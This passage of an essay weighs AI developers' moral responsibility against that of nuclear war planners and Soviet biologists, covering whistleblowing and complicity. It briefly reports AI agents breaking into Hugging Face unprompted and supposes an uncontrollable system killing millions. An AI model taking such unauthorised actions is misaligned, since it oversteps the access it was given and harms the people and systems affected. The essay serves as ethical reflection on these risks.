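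AI developers are also much freer to leave and speak than nuclear planners or Soviet biologists were. Carlini moved between two companies and explained why on his website. Hubinger and Marks said publicly that their employer's technology might kill everyone, and kept their jobs. A nuclear planner who disclosed details of SIOP-62 would have risked prison, and a Soviet biologist who spoke out might have risked his life. AI developers' silence is therefore harder to excuse. But disclosure achieves less when the main fact is already public. Americans in 1961 did not know how many people the war plan would kill in allied and neutral countries, whereas anyone can now read that AI researchers fear extinction. Insiders can still reveal narrower facts, such as a test that a model failed or a warning that managers ignored.

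The most important difference from nuclear war planning is that an AI catastrophe might happen without anyone ordering it. Under SIOP-62, somebody with authority over the bombers still had to send them, and the people who wrote the plan could hope that he never would. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face, nobody had told them to. If a much more capable system did something similar on a far larger scale, the last human decision might be to start a training run or connect a model to the internet, and the people who made that decision might consider it routine.

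Complicity requires a principal, someone who commits the wrong that others help with. If a machine nobody could control killed millions of people, there might be no human principal for the engineers to have helped. In that case, they could not say that they only built the machine and someone else chose to use it. They and the managers who told them to go ahead would be responsible for the killings themselves, rather than for helping someone else commit them.
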